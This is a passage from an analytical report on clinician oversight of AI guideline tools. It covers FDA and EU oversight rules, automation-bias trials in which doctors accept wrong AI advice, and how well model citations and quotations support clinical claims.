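$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 0.05 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.99^{36} \approx 0.30$$

So the risk per question is about 5 percent at average precision and 30 percent at the lowest, even though the risk for a single line looks negligible.

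The independence assumption is certainly wrong, and the true risk can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. Whether a doctor understands the section heading may determine whether they misapply none of the lines beneath it or all of them. Errors then cluster, so fewer questions go wrong than the formula predicts, but each of those questions has more errors. The risk is higher than predicted when a doctor is setting a pump and can enter only one rate. Choosing one wrong line then rules out choosing another, so the chance of an error is the sum of the individual chances, or 36 percent. With a risk of 1 percent per line, the chance of an error must lie between 1 and 36 percent, however the lines depend on each other.

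The formula also assigns the same risk to every surplus line. Suppose 35 of the 36 are harmless and the last gives the GTN dose for a different condition. A tool that showed only this line and the 4 relevant ones would have a precision of 0.80, but it would be almost as dangerous as one that showed all 36 surplus lines. A hospital checking whether surplus text is harmless should therefore look for lines that a doctor could mistake for the answer, and worry less about the precision score.

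Finally, the 1 percent may change with the length of the output. A doctor given 40 lines may skim them and make more mistakes per line, or may give up and open the guideline, which would be slower but safer.

### Independent review in the United States

American law uses the clinician's review to decide whether a tool needs regulation as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on how the agency interprets them. It isn't binding, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. In short, the software must:

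1. not analyse medical images or signals;
2. work with medical information, which explicitly includes clinical practice guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

A tool that prints guideline text seems well suited to meet these criteria, because it handles no images and the text it shows is the basis that the doctor needs to review. But two parts of FDA's reading of the fourth criterion cause difficulty for a tool that favours recall.

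Software for time-critical decisions can fail FDA's fourth criterion even if it shows its sources. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March 2026, FDA staff explained that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user doesn't have enough time to consider other information. For example, FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from a few routine facts, but it does regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Similarly, software that advises on the care pathway for chronic back pain can go unregulated, but software that advises on acute back pain after an injury cannot.

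Our ward doctor's question about GTN concerns a hypertensive emergency, and the *SafeLLM* questions include how to escalate an unstable tachycardia and when to activate the major haemorrhage protocol. These look time-critical in the ordinary sense, but the doctor also uses the same search box for many questions that can wait. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA moved the limit on time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not explain which decisions count as time-critical.

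The other difficulty is length. FDA recommends that software present the basis for its recommendations in a way that "avoids information overload", with the most decision-relevant information first and further detail available as needed. An answer that mixes 4 relevant lines with 36 surplus ones, all in guideline order, is hard to reconcile with this recommendation. A tool could show the same 40 lines and follow it much more closely by ranking them or collapsing the less relevant ones.

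The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a manufacturer can meet it through good design and labelling without showing that clinicians actually carry out the review. In the US, an intended review can mean that FDA doesn't examine the tool as a medical device. Assuming that clinicians do the review therefore matters more there than a similar assumption would in an English hazard log, where the doctor's filtering is one control that a safety officer can question.

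### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act rests on a similar premise but applies the duty to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Whether a tool that only retrieves guideline text is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A tool that tailors advice to a patient more clearly qualifies.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

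Together, the two articles cover most of the fourth claim in the reconstructed argument. They address skill explicitly and access to the source by implication. Neither sets a minimum review time or a rate at which overseers must catch errors. Doctors who are aware of automation bias may also fail to resist it, and could still follow a tool's wrong lines even if the provider put a warning about over-reliance on every screen.

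The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date that applies to manufacturers depends on the amended text.

### SmartGuideline in MHRA's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a programme in which MHRA and manufacturers test AI medical devices together to find gaps in the rules. The pilot included AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a RAG tool whose model writes answers based on NICE guidelines and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference. A second phase with seven other technologies ended in March 2026, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). MHRA says the report on the pilot isn't formal guidance, but the pilot shows how a regulator and a manufacturer scored the risks of a guideline tool.

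Doctors put clinical questions to SmartGuideline or to ChatGPT-4o, an older general model, without knowing which one they were using. The table gives results for an early and a later version of SmartGuideline.

| Test | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
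| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The tool produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, which is a strong result and means that the true rate is probably below about 0.7 percent. The early version avoided hallucinations but left out a lot of information, because its strict safety rules made it sensitive to small differences in wording. The later version was still somewhat sensitive to wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no response to a question about the "referral criteria" for the same condition.

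In this test, "omission" covers only cases in which the tool gave no answer or wrongly replied that it didn't have enough information. The MHRA concludes in its report that these cases carried no clinical risk, because there was nothing on which to base a decision. That is mostly fair, since a doctor who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, though some may conclude that no referral criteria exist. But the reasoning doesn't extend to an answer that gives the dose and leaves out the contraindication. Such an answer invents nothing and isn't blank, so it wouldn't count as either kind of error. Missing information of this kind was the main reason clinicians judged some of the RAG answers unsafe in the study by Lewis and colleagues.

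A second weakness of the scoring is that it lets an error's frequency affect its severity score. The method multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, using the highest of each across the two kinds of error. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, which counts as high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, which counts as low. SmartGuideline's hallucinations received the lowest severity score because the test found none. But severity should describe how bad an error would be if it happened, and an invented dose is no less harmful because it is rare. If SmartGuideline's hallucinations were given the same severity score as ChatGPT-4o's, which was 3, SmartGuideline would score 2 × 3 = 6. It would still rate as safer than ChatGPT-4o, but by a much smaller margin.

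The scores also measure the tool's answers before any doctor has acted on them. In a separate session, 19 trainee general practitioners tried the tool, and all felt that its answers had moderate or strong support from clinical consensus. Their confidence may be well placed, but the session didn't test whether they would have noticed an incomplete answer.

### Who is responsible when the filtering fails?

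Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, object to arrangements in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician makes the final decision. They argue that this can reduce the clinician to a sense check on the system while leaving them legally accountable for the result of a recommendation they neither fully understood nor controlled. On this view, the claim that clinicians will filter the text mainly determines who is blamed if they fail to do so.

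One argument for the tool's safety is that doctors already have a duty to filter what they read. A doctor who opens the guideline on severe hypertension without the tool has to find the right line, ignore the rest and decide whether the advice suits the patient. If they give the wrong dose, they can't blame the guideline for containing other doses. A doctor using a tool that prints some of the same lines has the same duty and less to read.

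This reply seems largely right about surplus text. In the earlier example with 4 relevant lines out of 47, the whole guideline has a precision of 0.09, so even a poor selection leaves the doctor less to filter than the full document does. An extraction tool is also easier to scrutinise than the systems that worry Lawton and colleagues most, because the doctor can read the guideline's own words and doesn't have to guess how the software reached a recommendation. The main reservation is that a selection can separate a line from the heading or condition that would have warned the doctor.

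The reply is much weaker for omissions. A doctor who reads only the tool's selection has no chance to see a contraindication that the tool left out, unlike a doctor who overlooks it while reading the whole guideline. The same applies when the tool picks the wrong guideline. In these cases the doctor is responsible for a choice that the software made, using a prompt and a cut-off that the doctor can't change and has probably never seen.

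The comparison with unaided reading also assumes that doctors have the same amount of time. In the UCLH study, the chatbot saved about a minute over three questions. If a hospital adopts the tool to save that minute and then expects its doctors to see more patients, the doctors will have less time to fulfil the same duty.

A manufacturer could also base the safety case on a comparison with unaided reading. It would then claim only that doctors make fewer errors with the tool than without it, rather than that nothing relevant is missing and surplus text is harmless. This claim is more modest and perhaps more honest, because doctors who search by hand surely miss things too. To support it, researchers would have to measure how often they do. The UCLH study couldn't measure this because it judged the chatbot against what the doctors had found by hand.

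## How often do clinicians accept wrong AI output?

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

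Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with planted errors.

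These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it got the first diagnosis right in only about 62 percent of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), compared with 90.5 percent for the first group. This estimate is rough, because a physician who caught one planted error may have stopped trusting the good advice too. A summary in NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

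Because consultation was voluntary, we can't blame the result on an experiment that forced advice on people who would normally have ignored it. Ignorance of the technology isn't a good explanation either, after 20 hours of training that included how to judge a model's output. The physicians also had 12.5 minutes per case on average, far longer than a ward doctor is likely to spend looking up a dose. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, though. It had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard on physicians with similar training.)

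A bigger limitation is that every physician had access to ChatGPT. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. If physicians without any AI would have scored about 62 percent on the altered cases, the planted errors did no harm beyond the missing help. That seems unlikely but possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another trial in which physicians scored 74 percent without an LLM and 76 percent with GPT-4. The cases were different, so the 74 percent is only a loose guide to what the physicians in Pakistan would have scored unaided.

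### How many would have made the same mistake anyway?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses with consultations in which the assistant produced suggestions but did not show them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, drawing on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

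When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 where it was hidden. After adjustment, the rates were 55.8 and 38.8 percent. About two thirds of the matching errors made when the suggestion was visible would probably have happened without the assistant, so the 55.8 percent rate likely overstates how often doctors accept wrong advice.

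This makes sense because the assistant had only the information from the conversation. If a doctor didn't ask about a key symptom, the assistant had no information about it either, and both could easily reach the same wrong diagnosis.

The remaining 17 points are the best estimate of how much the visible suggestion misled the doctors, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 5.19, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Overall, doctors did better with the assistant. They had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it, although the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, as they normally could.

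### Experience in the subject

Averages can hide large differences between doctors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 radiology residents, who read written reports on 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

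| Residents | Correct management, right estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (years 1 to 3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4 and 5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates had almost no effect on the advanced residents, whose accuracy dropped by one answer out of 75. The early-stage residents' accuracy fell most on cancers that the AI rated as lower risk. They chose the right management for these cancers in 12 of 25 answers, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right.

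The early-stage residents did have some doubts about the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. The advanced residents' median ratings were 5 and 1. A junior doctor may therefore suspect that the advice is wrong and still follow it, perhaps because they have no better answer.

A reader study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern and also included readings without AI. The AI marked harmless features of the arteries as suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

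In an earlier mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed readers suggestions from a purported AI program. According to Sánchez, the readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong.

Hospitals have reason to worry about senior doctors too. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so they already knew the subject on which the AI was wrong. Doctors usually consult a guideline tool about something they don't know or can't remember, so a consultant looking up an unfamiliar condition may respond more like the early-stage residents than the advanced ones.

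### The older record

Researchers were measuring this problem long before LLMs. Many counted "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults a system and switches to a wrong one. This measure leaves out mistakes the clinician would have made anyway.

A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012), cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found rates of 6 to 11 percent. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up a correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate of these "negative consultations", about 7 percent, with a newer kind of system. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with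 an AI estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which they credit to Lyell and Coiera (2017). In it, wrong advice from decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. The systems included programs for interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs) and for giving drugs. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a clinician who would be wrong in 20 percent of cases unaided would be wrong in about 25 percent with bad advice. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

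*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, describes another ECG study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Ten percent led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. We can't conclude from this 25 percent and the 6 percent rate of negative consultations that clinicians trusted the ECG program four times as much. The ECG study included only readings the computer had got wrong, whereas the rate of negative consultations may also count cases in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone.

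### Twelve harmful switches

A recent trial in lung pathology shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from microscope slides. Each pathologist read every case once with an AI program's prediction and once without it, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings.

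Accuracy rose from 83.2 percent without the AI to 91.7 percent with it. In 477 pairs of readings, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it. In only 12 pairs, a pathologist who was right without the AI gave its incorrect diagnosis when using it, which Guo and colleagues report as 0.2 percent of all readings with AI.

That is a fair measure of the overall harm but a poor one of how well pathologists resist bad advice, because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. In at least 81 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI was also wrong, so the AI could not have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

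| Readings counted | Number | Share with a harmful switch |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| AI was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| AI was wrong, pathologist was right without it | at most 39 | at least 31% |

The first row is the relevant one for deciding whether this program would do more good than harm in a similar laboratory. The last row is more informative about human checking as a safeguard, and it is much less reassuring. When the AI was wrong about a case that a pathologist got right unaided, the pathologist still accepted the error nearly a third of the time or more.

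Guo and colleagues also report that pathologists adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis in 77.5 percent of the 120 readings, which overstates how readily they accepted its errors. The figure counts all 93 readings in which the final diagnosis matched the AI's, including 81 in which the pathologist was also wrong without it. As with the Spanish consultations, many of these were probably hard cases that both got wrong. The AI may still have done some harm in these cases by confirming a mistake that the pathologist would otherwise have reconsidered.

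These percentages are all imprecise because eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 wrong readings come from only 15 cases if everyone saw the same prediction. "Switch" is also a loose term, because the two readings were weeks apart and some pathologists did the one with AI first. A few of the 12 switches may have occurred because people don't always give the same answer to the same slide twice.

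The overall rate of harm is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{harm per reading} = P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{harmful switch} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

In this trial, that is 0.023 × 0.10, or about 0.002. If the AI had been wrong in 20 percent of readings and the pathologists had behaved in the same way, the rate would have been about 2 percent, roughly nine times as high. The low figure in the trial therefore owes more to the accuracy of the program than to the vigilance of its users. (With a program that was wrong so often, the pathologists would presumably have trusted it less, so 2 percent may be too high.)

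Pathologists also rejected correct advice from the AI. With its help, they were still wrong in about 8 percent of readings, or roughly 440. The AI was wrong in only 94 of those. In the other 350 or so, the AI showed the correct diagnosis and the pathologist gave a different one. By this count, these pathologists made many more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, so training that only made them more suspicious of the AI could easily have made their results worse.

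### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

Most of these results come from experiments in which participants knew researchers were assessing them and no patient depended on the answer. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of overreliance in real clinics. Their trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report containing the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

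Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's report from the notes of those who didn't. The notes might have differed if specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, but the classifier did no better than chance. Its F1 was 0.57, the same as for a coin toss. (About two thirds of the notes came from consultations with a report, so random guessing would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.50.) The researchers also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately.

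They call this compelling evidence that the doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's text. That seems right about copying, but the specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes.

The result is much weaker evidence on whether doctors accept wrong advice. Tao and colleagues planted no errors, and the chatbot rarely contradicted the doctors. Its reports agreed with the specialists' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7 percent of cases, and across history, diagnosis and tests they disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. If a chatbot mostly suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, the notes will look the same whether the doctor thinks independently or accepts everything. If one specialist in fifty had adopted a wrong diagnosis, a classifier designed to detect general differences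 between hundreds of notes would almost certainly have missed it.

The doctors' own answers also suggest that the chatbot had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 picked its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. They may have used the diagnoses mainly as confirmation or as a reminder, a sensible use that would be hard to detect.

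The specialists in the trial worked in a busy clinic and spent an average of 15 seconds on the chatbot's report before seeing the patient, while the physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes available per case.

### False advice and true text for another patient

The experiments with planted errors tested how clinicians respond to false advice. When a guideline tool displays stored text, the text is normally correct, but the risk is that it doesn't apply to the patient being treated.

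The acceptance rates found in experiments with false advice may be too low for errors in which a tool gives correct guidance for the wrong condition. If a tool invents a starting rate for GTN that is ten times too high, a doctor who has used the drug before might notice the error, and anyone who opens the guideline will find a different rate. If the tool instead gives the correct GTN rate for another condition, the number looks plausible and appears in the guideline.

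There are also reasons to think these rates are too high for tools that retrieve guidelines. ChatGPT's altered recommendations gave physicians a diagnosis, and the false alerts in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues warned students against a particular drug. A list of guideline lines doesn't single out one as the answer, so the doctor knows they have to choose, and each line often states which patients it applies to.

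How often a tool is wrong also matters. The lung pathology program was wrong in 2 percent of readings, so its users had good reason to expect it to be right. More than half of the UCLH chatbot's output was surplus. Doctors would learn within a few questions that they have to sort through it, which might make them more careful. But by the formula above, they would also need to be much more careful, because most answers contain lines that don't apply.

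None of the experiments described here showed doctors a mix of accurate guideline lines, only some of which applied to the case, and counted how often they acted on one that didn't apply. Studies of AI-written consultation notes come somewhat closer. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians removed passages that didn't fit the clinical context, such as advice on medication that was irrelevant to their specialty. This suggests that clinicians filter at least some irrelevant text without prompting, but a study of edits doesn't show how much they left in.

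Human review can also be very effective when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Doctors checking such a note can compare it with a conversation they remember, but when they ask a guideline tool for a dose they don't know, they have nothing to compare the answer with.

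The closest match may be two older studies in the review by Goddard and colleagues. In Westbrook and colleagues (2005) and McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), clinicians answered clinical questions before and after looking them up in online resources, and some changed a right answer to a wrong one. The resources were ordinary medical references, so most of what the clinicians read was presumably true, and they probably misread it or applied text that didn't fit the question. Searching was slower and clumsier than with a modern guideline tool, and the clinicians chose their own sources. Even so, Goddard and colleagues' range of 6 to 11 percent, which draws partly on studies like these, is probably a better first guess for filtering than the much higher error rates from trials with planted false diagnoses.

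## Do citations and quotations help clinicians check?

The physicians in Pakistan who accepted errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations did not see the evidence behind them. A tool that shows its sources should be safer, because a doctor can compare the answer with the guideline and reject it if the two disagree. FDA's fourth criterion, that a clinician be able to review the basis of each recommendation, rests on the same assumption.

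*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, divides this check into three questions: whether the source is real, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and what they plan to do. A list of references often answers only the first. A doctor using a guideline tool also has to check whether the answer is complete, which a citation can't show because it leads only to text the tool used.

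### Forty-six physicians and a tool with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what physicians do with cited evidence. They recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a RAG tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

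Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent unaided to 82.6 percent with CORA. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. The physicians were also told not to look anything up, which they could normally do.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave, because they stayed wrong in 61 decisions where CORA was right and kept a right answer in only 31 where it was wrong. With a less accurate tool, accepting every answer could easily lower their score.

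Chanda and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two rates, which count only decisions where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{doctor adopts CORA's right answer}}{\text{doctor was wrong, CORA was right}} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{doctor keeps own right answer}}{\text{doctor was right, CORA was wrong}} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

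A perfect judge of advice would score 100 percent on both. A doctor who accepted everything would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, so these physicians were clearly not just deferring to the tool. (The 48 decisions account for 17 of the 23 overturned answers. In the other six, the doctor abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, which was probably a slip.)

The rates look very different when split by whether the doctor thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

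| Situation | What the doctor should do | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors who saw that the passages didn't support a wrong answer nearly always rejected it. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. As the first row shows, doctors also mostly ignored a right answer when they found no support for it, so poor citations can lead them to miss good advice.

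The second row is based on only 23 and 25 decisions, and its 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 17 to 53 percent and 79 to 100 percent. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

A more serious problem is that nobody randomised the perceived support. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who already half believed it may have read a vague passage as support. The rating would then be partly a result of being persuaded, not the cause. Some questions may also have had a wrong option that both attracted unsure doctors and matched something in the textbook. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in answers even when the researchers picked them at random. That suggests citations have some effect of their own, but the participants weren't experts and the outcome was stated trust.

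Perceived support was still a useful signal on average. Three physicians rated the same citations for 192 questions. CORA answered correctly 92.9 percent of the time when a majority saw support and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But most of its answers had apparent support, so a doctor who rejected all the others would still be left with 11 of its 24 errors.

In some ways this was a favourable test for citations. The study platform required doctors to judge every passage, and it highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA's search had rated its evidence as sufficient, which excluded more than half of the original pool. But they hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, which doctors would normally use to help judge whether a passage applies.

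### From a claim to full support

A passage can look supportive because it supports part of the answer. In their study of four American guidelines, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's quotations cover the whole of a claim. Fourteen models from six companies answered the 222 questions in two or three sentences, with a quotation after each claim. Each answer then went through four stages:

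1. A model picked out the sentences that make a clinical claim.
2. The software checked whether a citation covered each claim.
3. Code checked that the quotation appears in the cited section.
4. A model judged whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none. It saw only the question, the claim and its quotations.

The table follows the claims of six of the models through these stages. All percentages are shares of that model's claims.

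| Model | Claims | With a citation | With an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
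| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often failed to attach a citation or altered the words it quoted. The larger models rarely made either mistake, but their quotations did not always fully support their claims. Claude Opus 5 had an exact quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5 mini had the best result, but more than a fifth of its claims still went further than the quotations.

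In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The accompanying quotation gives the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention 12 weeks. A doctor who sees "81 mg" in both places could easily consider the whole sentence checked, although nothing on the screen confirms when to start.

Most of the shortfalls were additions of this kind (347 of 401 for Claude Opus 5). In another 40 claims, the model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, and in nine it extended the recommendation to a broader group of patients. These last two kinds may be harder to notice, because the drug and dose match the guideline and only a word such as "should" or the patient group differs.

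The additions were usually in the guideline, but the model had left the supporting text out of its quotation. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and it found the missing evidence for 316 of 345 partly supported claims that contained an addition. Counting these as supported would raise the share of supported claims to 85.1 percent. The search found nothing for the other 29, and a reader can't tell these from the 316 without opening the section, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary. An average answer from Claude Opus 5 has three claims, about two of which leave the reader something to look up. Answers from GPT-5 mini leave the reader about one such claim in every two answers.

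The 37.1 percent is probably somewhat too low. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts. They judged four or five of the 30 claims the model had called "partly supported" to be fully supported, and never downgraded a "fully supported" one. Correcting for this would raise the figure for Claude Opus 5 to about 45 percent. Two repeat runs also gave higher figures, about 43 percent. However, a different judge model gave stricter verdicts, and none of these adjustments brings the figure close to 98 percent.

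Claude Opus 5 also writes long sentences, which are harder to support with a quotation. About half of its claims with an exact quotation are at least 35 words long, and the quotations fully support only 28 percent of those, compared with 59 percent of claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so long sentences explain only part of the difference.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well quotations support claims. The original prompt asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for one that supports every point of the claim, full support rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3 to 88.6 percent for GPT-5 mini. Across all the models, the quotations became 27 percent longer on average. Designers therefore face much the same trade-off with quotations as with guideline lines, because fuller support gives the doctor more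 to read.

### Are the references real?

Many tools cite whole papers and leave the reader to find the relevant passage. The cited paper may also be irrelevant or may not exist. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) asked models about rare neuromuscular diseases and looked up the PubMed number of every paper they cited. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 such numbers when prompted for citations. Of these, 15.3 percent led to a relevant paper, 5.9 percent didn't exist, and 78.9 percent belonged to real papers on other topics, which a reader would not have caught by checking only that the link worked.

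*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34 percent of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines were correct in every bibliographic detail. The rest included citations with minor typing errors, so the share of useless references may be much smaller than half. The study didn't check whether the cited papers supported the model's claims, so its authors call the figure an upper bound on citation reliability.

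Tools that search a database before answering do much better on this question. US doctors send one such tool, OpenEvidence, more than a million questions a day. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts, confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every tool it tested except OpenEvidence returned invented citations.

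Lotan and colleagues checked whether OpenEvidence's references exist and what kind of papers they are, but not whether the papers support its claims. Their result therefore corresponds to the early stages of the study by Zhang and colleagues, where most models did very well too. The number of citations is also a problem, because OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 per prompt, far more than a doctor could read between patients.

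A cited paper may also be real but retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues report in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that freely available AI tools failed to detect or properly flag retracted papers, and that OpenEvidence identified them with low accuracy.

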